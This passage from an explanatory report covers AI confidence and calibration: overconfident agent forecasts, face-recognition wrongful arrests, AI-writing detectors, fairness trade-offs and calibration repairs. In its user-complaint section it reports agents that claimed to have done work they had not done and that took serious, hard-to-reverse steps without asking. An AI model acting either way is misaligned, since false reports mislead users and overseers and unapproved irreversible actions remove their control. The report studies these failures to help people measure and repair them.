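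In an ordinary review, the models mostly listed good features of the code. When told to look for bugs, they searched for ways it could fail. On one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line addition an 85% chance of working because it matched the surrounding code. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would drop the new information, and the code did fail.

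Lower forecasts could also be closer to the truth just because most tasks failed. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on successful and failed tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the search for bugs lowered the model's forecasts in general without helping it identify the failures. A simple statistical correction to its ordinary forecasts did better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 instead of 0.30. But since the ordinary forecasts had an AUC of only 0.58, the correction must have worked mainly by moving them all towards 35%.

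For the other two models, forecasts fell more on failures than on successes. Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the search found real problems, although neither difference is statistically significant on its own. Across the three models, the share of failures with a forecast of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. That improvement is worth the extra 30 cents or so per task, but a system that accepted work at the 70% threshold would still accept nearly half of the failures.

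Asking three models for a forecast didn't solve the problem either. Before the tasks, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would probably succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These figures probably overstate how overconfident agents are in ordinary use. The tasks were hard, and models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. The reviewing model also could not run the code, which a programmer would normally do first. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models.

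### Good at ranking, bad as a probability

On other kinds of task, agents' confidence has been much better at separating success from failure. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and give a confidence score at every step. The final step's score had an average AUC of 0.85. But where the study compared confidence with accuracy, the agents' stated confidence averaged 65%, while they were right about 31% of the time.

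The two studies may differ because an agent that has found the right person or place can check it against every clue in the question, whereas code can look right and still fail. But the studies agree that confidence in the middle of a task is unreliable. Halfway through a search, no measure of confidence had an average AUC above 0.60. Agents often switched to a new line of search, on average 8.5 times per question in one of the three question sets, so their confidence halfway through often referred to an approach they later dropped. It was more effective to let an agent finish, then have it start again if its final confidence was low.

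*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) also distinguishes ranking from probability. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. With the simplest prompt, its final confidence had an AUC of about 0.85 on shopping and household tasks. On tasks that used copies of real websites, the AUC was 0.42, so failed attempts tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own progress as they acted in an environment. They were generally overconfident, but the AUC of their confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.

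As with the two imaginary models compared earlier, a good ranking is enough for a team that can check only a fixed number of tasks. The cost rule needs a probability, which these agents can't provide without recalibration. (Training agents on the outcomes of their own tasks, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes, is among the repairs discussed later.)

A good ranking can also come from something other than confidence. On the household tasks, Matsnev combined the confidence from every step into one figure, which had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.96. Random numbers combined the same way reached 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts took more steps, and the combined figure tends to fall as the number of steps grows, so it mostly measured length. Developers who want to detect failures on such tasks could count the steps instead.

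Low confidence can also have causes that a reviewer can't fix. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, the agent should ask for one. When Matsnev had agents report separately how unclear the request was, they got better at asking for missing details. But the extra questions seemed to distract them from the task. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the fullest one.

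### Telling an agent to check its work

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents solve scientific problems, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, with access to published specialist models. In some runs, the agents also had to predict their score, rather than a probability. On average, they expected to do better than they did.

The researchers varied how firmly they told agents to verify their answers. The strongest instruction was not to submit an answer unless the agent's own checks were convincing. Firmer instructions raised the share of runs in which agents checked answers against reference data only from 19% to 22%. In about three quarters of runs, agents checked only whether the answer had the right format.

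A tool that scored an agent's current answer had a much larger effect. Use of reference data roughly tripled, and for one model the average overestimate fell from 9.3% to 0.2% of the gap between its score without tools and the specialist's. Part of this improvement was inevitable, because the tool compared answers with the correct solutions and an agent could report the score it had just seen. Few real tasks come with such a tool, but the result shows that agents will use a check if they have one, such as a set of tests in programming.

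Claude Sonnet 5 was much closer to the truth without the tool. On three of the tasks, it underestimated its score by an average of 1.6% of the gap, while Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, overestimated its own by 9.2%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, which also exclude runs that ended before the agent submitted an answer. The averages are still better evidence about recent models than Kaddour and colleagues' results, and they suggest that agents are not inevitably overconfident.

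The same study found that agents handed over work they should have kept. On one set of astronomy questions, the general model was 97% accurate alone, while the specialist model available to it was 67% accurate. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored 69% on average. Passing work to another model is a safeguard only if that model is better, and these agents rarely found out whether it was.

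### How errors add up over many steps

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, its chance of completing a task of $n$ steps is $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 94% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |

An agent that estimates its accuracy at 99% per step when it is really 95% will therefore overestimate its chance of finishing by 46 percentage points. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) warns developers about this effect, because a threshold that seems strict for a single decision may be far too loose for a chain of them.

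Real agents do recover from some errors, as the changes of direction in the web searches show. If an agent that is 95% accurate per step notices and corrects four in five of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99% per step and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, leaving more of the others error-free. The table therefore illustrates a risk more than it predicts actual success rates, and it fits best where each step relies on the last and nothing reveals a mistake.

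The calculation also helps decide where to put a human check. Suppose an error at any of 20 steps ruins a task worth $100, and each step is 95% accurate. Reviewing every step at $5 would cost $100, as much as the task is worth. A single $5 review at the end would prevent an expected loss of $64, if the reviewer can find and undo the error. If a step cannot be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a file, the check has to come before it.

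### What users report

Experiments like these don't show how often overconfidence causes trouble in everyday use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find descriptions of agents that carried out a task in a way the user did not want, and sorted them into 23 categories. Of 6,623 such complaints, 237 (3.6%) were about an agent that expressed too much certainty.

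Related complaints were more common. In 679 cases (10.3%), the agent had reported doing something it had not done. Another 276 (4.2%) were about agents that took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) were about agents that asked for permission too often. Setting a confidence threshold too low or too high could produce these last two problems, respectively, but the posts rarely show whether a confidence score was involved.

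The 3.6% is a share of complaints, not of tasks, and is a poor measure of how common the problem is. When Mittal and colleagues described unwarranted certainty to 17 experienced users of agents, 13 had encountered it. Across all 23 categories, the number of complaints on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many users had experienced the problem. People may not bother to post about something so familiar, and they can only complain about errors they have discovered. In the same survey of 73 users, people considered the most severe failures also the hardest to notice.

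## Who is harmed when institutions read a score as proof?

When a police force or a university trusts a score too much, it usually harms someone who never saw the score and had no say in its use. A company that trusts its invoice software too much, by contrast, loses its own money.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The city is more than 300 miles away, and Dillon says he has never been there. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which announced the lawsuit in June 2026 in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. Most of the details below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side.

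On 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The police pictures of him were apparently photographs of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. They were low-resolution, and his face was turned at an angle and partly in shadow. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a face-recognition program. The investigator noted on 15 December that the pictures had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other people the search had returned, what their scores were, or that the pictures were poor.

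The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls denying everything and mentioning a scar that runs from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, the manager picked his photograph out of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of licence-plate cameras found no trace of his two vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The case record has no entries for the next six months, until the investigator applied for an arrest warrant.

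According to the complaint, the application included the 93% figure and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the licence-plate search, the distance from Dillon's home and the fact that the man was a regular customer. The last two facts mattered more than the failed search, because a man who lives five hours away is very unlikely to be a regular at a fast-food restaurant. The search proved little, since cameras don't cover every road.

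Dillon spent a night in jail. To get out, he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

The agencies involved place the responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police told the local television station Action News Jax, in *AI, Wrong Guy*, that prosecutors alone decide whether a warrant goes ahead. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, told the station that a face-recognition match is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. If an officer offered him such a match, he said, "I would probably kick you out of my office". He said he could not discuss the Jacksonville Beach investigation.

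The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the face-recognition system that the ACLU says produced the match. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that the office said it had trained officers properly and that liability rests solely with the officer who made the decision. The ACLU's original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version does not.

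### Other wrongful arrests

The ACLU counts 15 people, including Dillon, whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false match. Some lost far more than he did. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail, according to Dillon's complaint, or more than 50 days, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). The ACLU reports that he lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

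The count is probably too low, because the ACLU does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky comes up below. The count is also not an error rate, because it leaves out searches that led to the right person or to nobody.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% probability

A face-recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates a similarity score from how close two templates are. Developers can choose any scale for the score, so the same two photographs might score 93% in one program and 710 out of 1,000 in another.

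But the chance that a match is right depends on how many other faces the program searched and whether the culprit's face was among them, and nobody can learn either from the two photographs.

Imagine a database of 10 million people and a program that wrongly matches an innocent person only once in every million comparisons. There is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database and, if so, a 90% chance that the search finds them. On average, a search returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true matches and 10 false ones, so only about 4% of matches are right. In general, if $N$ is the number of faces, $f$ the rate of false matches, $g$ the chance that the culprit is in the database and $h$ the chance of finding them if so, then

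$$\text{share of matches that are right} = \frac{gh}{gh + Nf} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 10} \approx 4\%.$$

The table shows what happens when only the size of the database changes.

| Faces in the database | False matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 1% |

The same program with the same cut-off is therefore excellent for checking a short list of suspects and very unreliable for searching a whole state. The last row uses the number of images the Pinellas system held in 2022, according to the complaint. It does not estimate that system's accuracy, because the other figures are invented and many people probably appear in the system more than once. A larger database is also more likely to include the culprit, but even if the culprit were certain to be among the 38.5 million,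 only 2% of matches would be right.

Police can do better than choosing a match at random, since the culprit will often have the highest score. But even if the culprit came first whenever the search found them, the top match would be right in only 45% of searches of the 10 million faces. That makes it a useful lead, but more likely wrong than right. With about ten false matches per search, the program will almost always return somebody, even when the culprit isn't in the database.

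Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, gave a similar estimate. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case quotes him as saying that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used nothing else. His figure was an impression rather than a measurement, and its close agreement with the illustration is a coincidence.

### How a lookalike misleads a witness

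A lineup is supposed to provide independent evidence. Police put the suspect's photograph among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, and ask a witness whether the culprit is there. If an anonymous tip, for example, leads police to suspect an innocent man, there is no particular reason for him to look like the culprit or for the witness to choose him.

A face-recognition search removes this protection, because it selects people for their resemblance to the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, but the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. An honest witness who compares the photographs with her memory will tend to pick the lookalike.

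Suppose the top match has a 45% chance of being the culprit, as above, and that witnesses pick the real culprit 80% of the time when he is in the lineup. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, the odds of guilt after a positive identification are

$$\frac{0.45}{0.55} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10} \approx 6.5,$$

which is a probability of 87%. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 60% of the time, the second fraction falls to 0.80/0.60. The probability of guilt is then only 52%, so the lineup has added very little to the 45% from the search.

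The warrant application in Dillon's case described him as the "same subject" that the sergeant had identified with face recognition. A judge could easily take this for two separate pieces of evidence. The manager's certainty did not make her choice more independent either, especially as more than two months had passed and she had been busy with her work on the night. (Action News Jax reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, but the complaint describes only one.)

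According to the complaint, police showed witnesses such a lineup in more than half of the 15 known cases. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, officers compared the two photographs themselves and thought they looked alike. Their comparison was no more independent than a lineup, because the program had returned the photograph for its resemblance.

### Was the investigation to blame?

Every agency in Dillon's case agrees that a match is only a lead, so one could argue that the score was not to blame. The trade publication Biometric Update takes roughly this view in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, which blames the police for not following established practice.

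The investigator could have compared Dillon's scar with the footage or looked for the suspect's earlier visits to the restaurant. Biometric Update, citing a local report, says prosecutors cleared Dillon after he sent them text messages suggesting he had worked a normal day. Police could have asked him for those messages eight months before they arrested him. Payne (2026) likewise found failures at nearly every step of the process in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, an investigation of a face-recognition arrest in Jacksonville.

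People have also come under suspicion without a high score. According to Dillon's complaint, the same Florida system matched Willie Allen Lynch with only low confidence in 2015, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph as the likely culprit in a drug sale. A bank investigator told one police department that face-recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams, and told two others only that she had been "recognized", so removing percentages from search results would have made no difference to her.

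However, the search was the only reason anyone suspected Dillon. The phrase "93% match" then passed unchanged from the sergeant to the investigator's notes and to the judge. None of these people could tell from it how likely Dillon was to be guilty. Jacksonville Beach's written policy already called face-recognition results "strictly investigative leads" but, according to the complaint, did not explain what further evidence an officer needed. An officer could reasonably have thought a lineup was enough.

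Blaming the investigation also does not explain why so many departments made the same mistake despite similar warnings. Automation bias is probably part of the reason, though these cases do not show how large its effect was. A message such as "one of 20 similar faces, and the man you want may not be among them" would have been harder to mistake for proof, but whether it would have led this investigator to check is unknown.

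Courts have not settled how much further evidence police need to arrest someone after a face recognition match. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective who had allegedly identified him as a cheque fraudster from a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

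A year earlier, another federal judge had dismissed a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Police had used a lineup as well as a facial recognition match. If courts accept such lineups as corroboration, a rule against arrests based on a match alone will not protect people in Dillon's position.

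Yu and Wessler report that Detroit and Indiana now bar police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a lineup. Detroit adopted its rule as part of a settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested.

### Percentages from AI-writing detectors

Universities face a similar problem with software that tries to detect AI-written essays. Turnitin, one of the most widely used detectors, gives each document a percentage. The company explains in its guidance that this is the share of eligible text its model classifies as AI-written, and warns teachers not to punish students on that basis alone. A score of 100% therefore means that the model classified all of the eligible text as AI-written, not that the student is certain to have cheated.

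As with faces, the probability that a flag is correct depends on what else the detector examined. A detector might flag 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it will flag 80 correctly and 9 wrongly, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it will flag 8 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so most of the students it flags will be innocent. The teacher sees the same kind of report in both cases.

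One dispute of this kind has reached a judgment. Turnitin scored a history essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, as 100% AI-generated. Newby, who is autistic, had written it with support from tutors in a university programme and denied using AI. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported him, according to the law firm LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*. In December 2024, a university official found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offence could have led to expulsion.

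Newby gave the university reports from two other detectors that classified his essay as human-written. These were no better as proof than Turnitin's report, since a detector can also miss AI text, but they should have led the university to look for other evidence, such as drafts or an account from his tutors. Newby had nothing specific to answer, because the report against him did not explain how Turnitin had reached its score (*Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, an article on a Long Island news site).

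In January 2026, a New York state judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newsday quotes her ruling that the university's decisions were "without valid basis and devoid of reason". CBS News describes the outcome as a finding that he did not use AI, but the quoted words are about the university's decisions, not who wrote the essay. The case also doesn't establish how often Turnitin is wrong.

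A wrongly accused student is in some ways worse off than a wrongly identified suspect. Dillon could point to his scar, his work and the 300 miles between his home and the restaurant. A student who wrote an essay alone at home may have little evidence of having written it besides the essay itself.

### How an average hides differences between groups

A score can also be well calibrated on average but wrong for one group of people, just as it can be for one kind of question. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide whether applications are complete, and the model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 of its decisions.

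| Applicants | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 680 | 85% | 80% |
| Group B | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) for everyone is zero. But the model is underconfident by 5 points for group A and overconfident by 20 points for group B. If the office accepts decisions at 80% confidence without review, it will wrongly decide 15% of applications from group A and 40% of those from group B. The groups might differ in age, in handwriting or in the kind of document they send. (People can also respond differently to the same expression of confidence, as speakers of different languages do.)

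Face recognition can produce the same effect when it uses a single cut-off. If a database holds 5 million people from each of two groups, and the false-match rate is one per million in the first group and five per million in the second, a search will return 5 false matches from the first group and 25 from the second. The average rate of three per million does not show that five out of six false matches are in the second group.

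Most of the people in the known wrongful arrests are Black, though Dillon is white. Yu and Wessler report that several studies found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. Biometric Update points out that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests. Both findings can be true, because police may use older algorithms or worse pictures than the tests do. The arrests alone cannot show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software, since they also depend on whom police search for and how carefully they check a match.

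### Why equal calibration does not mean equal errors

One fix is to calibrate the scores separately for each group, so that a score of 80% means the same probability in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this usually prevents errors from falling equally on both groups, which is another kind of fairness.

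Some American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. Defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both findings can be true at the same time.

In a simpler example, a lender's model gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% probability of default, and the lender rejects everyone at 80%.

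| Group | Score | People | Default | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 20% | 90 | 18 | 72 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But the lender refuses 10 of the 50 people in group A who would have repaid (20%), and only 2 of the 74 in group B (3%). A reliable borrower in group A is about seven times as likely to be turned away as one in group B.

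Better calibration cannot fix this. Let $p$ be the share of a group that defaults, $x$ the average score of those who repay and $y$ the average score of those who default. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share that defaults, so

$$py + (1-p)x = p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Equal treatment in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. The left side is then the same too, so both groups must have the same default rate $p$. The only exception is a model that predicts perfectly, with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$.

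When groups differ and its model is imperfect, an institution therefore has to choose between treating people with the same risk alike and making wrongful refusals equally common in each group. The lender could equalise wrongful refusals by using different cut-offs, but it would then accept some people in group A while refusing people in group B whose risk is the same or lower. Which is fairer is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on why the default rates differ.

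### When declining to answer widens the gap

A confidence threshold should reduce errors among the answers that software accepts. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the benefit can go mostly to groups the model already serves well. They found this across five image and text datasets, and for some groups accuracy even fell as the model declined more cases.

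This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that works for most cases. A model that has mostly seen waterbirds photographed on water may be confident that a duck in a field is a land bird. Raising the threshold will keep that error and may remove less confident answers that were right. An invented example shows the effect:

| Group | Answers | Accuracy | Answers kept | Accuracy of answers kept |
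|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 92% | 800 | 96% |
| Minority | 100 | 60% | 50 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 89% | 850 | 93% |

Overall accuracy rises by about four points, but the gap between the groups grows from 32 points to 46. The model also declines half of the minority's cases, compared with a ninth of the majority's.

Who is harmed depends on what happens to the cases the model declines. If nobody deals with them, the minority gets fewer and worse answers. If a careful person decides them all correctly, final accuracy is 96% for the majority and 75% for the minority, and the gap shrinks to 21 points. So a threshold can help the group that the model serves badly, but only if there are enough good reviewers to decide the declined cases. Jones and colleagues also found that abstention improved accuracy for every group in models trained to perform about equally well across groups.

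### Personas that change confidence but not accuracy

A language model's stated confidence can also follow stereotypes about people. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 to answer questions in different roles, such as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence changed with stereotypes about these roles, but their accuracy stayed the same. If a model is equally accurate in two roles but differs in average confidence, it must be miscalibrated in at least one of them.

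The study gave the roles to the models, not to the users, so it does not show that chatbots express different confidence to different users. All three models also date from 2024. But companies often give their chatbots a character. If a bank's chatbot plays a senior adviser for some customers and a young trainee for others, both groups may get equally reliable answers, but the first group will have less reason to check them.

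## How much can be repaired, and which failures remain?

With little effort, developers can often make a model's average confidence match its accuracy. It is harder to make the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and harder still to keep either improvement when the questions change.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair works on a classifier's raw scores. Before softmax turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities, temperature scaling divides all of them by one positive number $T$, called the temperature:

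$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox gave 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the scores by $T = 2$ changes these to about 51%, 31% and 19%. The network still answers "cat", because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order.

The confidence does change, and always in the same direction. If $m$ is the category with the highest score, the confidence is

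$$p_m(T) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_m - z_j)/T}}.$$

Raising $T$ shrinks every gap $z_m - z_j$, which makes the sum larger and the confidence lower. Average confidence therefore falls smoothly as $T$ rises, from nearly 100% towards an even split between the categories, while accuracy stays fixed. At some temperature the two are equal. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes a method that searches for this temperature using labelled examples the network has not trained on. The more common method picks the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable.

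Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling on the 110-layer image classifier described earlier and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method reduced the ECE in 18 of their 19 combinations of network and dataset, and in the exception the ECE was already below 1%. Fitting took a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of one, fitted the quirks of the small labelled set and raised the same classifier's ECE to 25.5%.

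Temperature scaling doesn't remove any errors, because the answers stay the same. With two categories, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUC cannot improve. Mattei and Loureiro proved that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes an answer. They also warn that if the network happens to get every example in a small labelled set right, the fit pushes $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 100%. Developers can prevent this by requiring $T$ to be at least 1, so that the correction can only lower confidence.

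Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single number, may not be enough for a language model. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it only partly corrected a model trained on human preferences, and high-confidence answers remained overconfident. It also needs the model's scores or token probabilities, which some providers do not reveal.

### A reward for accurate confidence

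Another approach changes the training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

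Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating the true probability pays best. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2,$$

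which is highest when $q = p$. The maximum, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty has this second property. A reward for calibration alone gives full marks to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, that answer scores 0. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, giving a deliberately wrong answer could again be the better strategy. At $p = 0.5$, an answer with accurate confidence would score an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would score 0.

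Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. After ordinary training, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same ECE and AUC. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1%, the ECE was 0.03 and the AUC was 0.69. Unlike the training that Wang and colleagues tested, this reward improved both the ranking and the percentages. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

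The method requires access to the model's parameters and many questions with known answers. The tests used one small model, so they do not show how much a leading commercial model would improve.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

People who cannot retrain a model can still change how they ask for its confidence. As described earlier, models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore have the software put the question and the model's answer together in a user's message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct.

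Across the six open models, this repair reduced the average ECE by 0.10 for token probabilities, 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.26 for verbal ratings. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were between 0.08 and 0.11. The repair requires one extra request to the model but no labelled examples.

Much of the overconfidence remained. Each question had four options and one right answer, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When they appeared to be the user's, it still averaged between 135% and 243%. These averages cover all four options, so the improvement may be different for the answers a model chooses.

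### Asking the same question several times

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Repeated sampling collects several answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence, so the user doesn't need token probabilities. If eight of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%.

For open answers, software first has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a method called semantic entropy. The researchers sampled five answers, used another model to group answers that imply each other, and calculated

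$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Five matching answers give 0, four against one give 0.50, and five different answers give 1.61.

Confidence estimates based on agreement can be better calibrated than those based on token probabilities. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an agreement-based method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 on mathematics problems in languages not used for calibration, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

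Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage can work even better. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Agreement with three extra answers had an AUC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, while stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, which limits how well agreement can rank answers, and DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. But the contrast with Kumaran's results, where stated confidence was barely better than chance, suggests that developers need to test each measure on their own model and questions.

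Some apparent overconfidence in such tests comes from marking errors. Meyer and colleagues checked the answers that the automatic marking had rejected and found that several were correct, such as a fuller version of a person's name. DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after they corrected the marks and dropped one disputed question.

### Learning from an agent's whole run

An agent's final step can look sound even if it chose the wrong tool at the start. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, therefore use token probabilities from every step. They reduce each run to 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A simple formula turns these into a probability of success:

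$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{48}$ are the numbers that describe the run. The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to past runs whose success or failure they know. This fitting leaves the agent unchanged, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* proposes training the agent itself on such outcomes.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, whole run |
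|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The last row, from a very hard exam across many subjects, has the largest gain in calibration and the smallest in discrimination. The agents failed most of these questions, so much of the gain probably came from lowering confidence on all of them. That would stop software from accepting the answers automatically, but it would do little to help a reviewer find the few correct ones. The true ECE may also differ from the reported 0.03, because an AI judge marked the runs and disagreed with human experts on 5% to 10% of the runs the experts checked.

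### Questions unlike the ones used for the repair

A repair that learns from labelled examples works best when later inputs resemble those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens under distribution shift, a change in the kind of input a model receives. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths.

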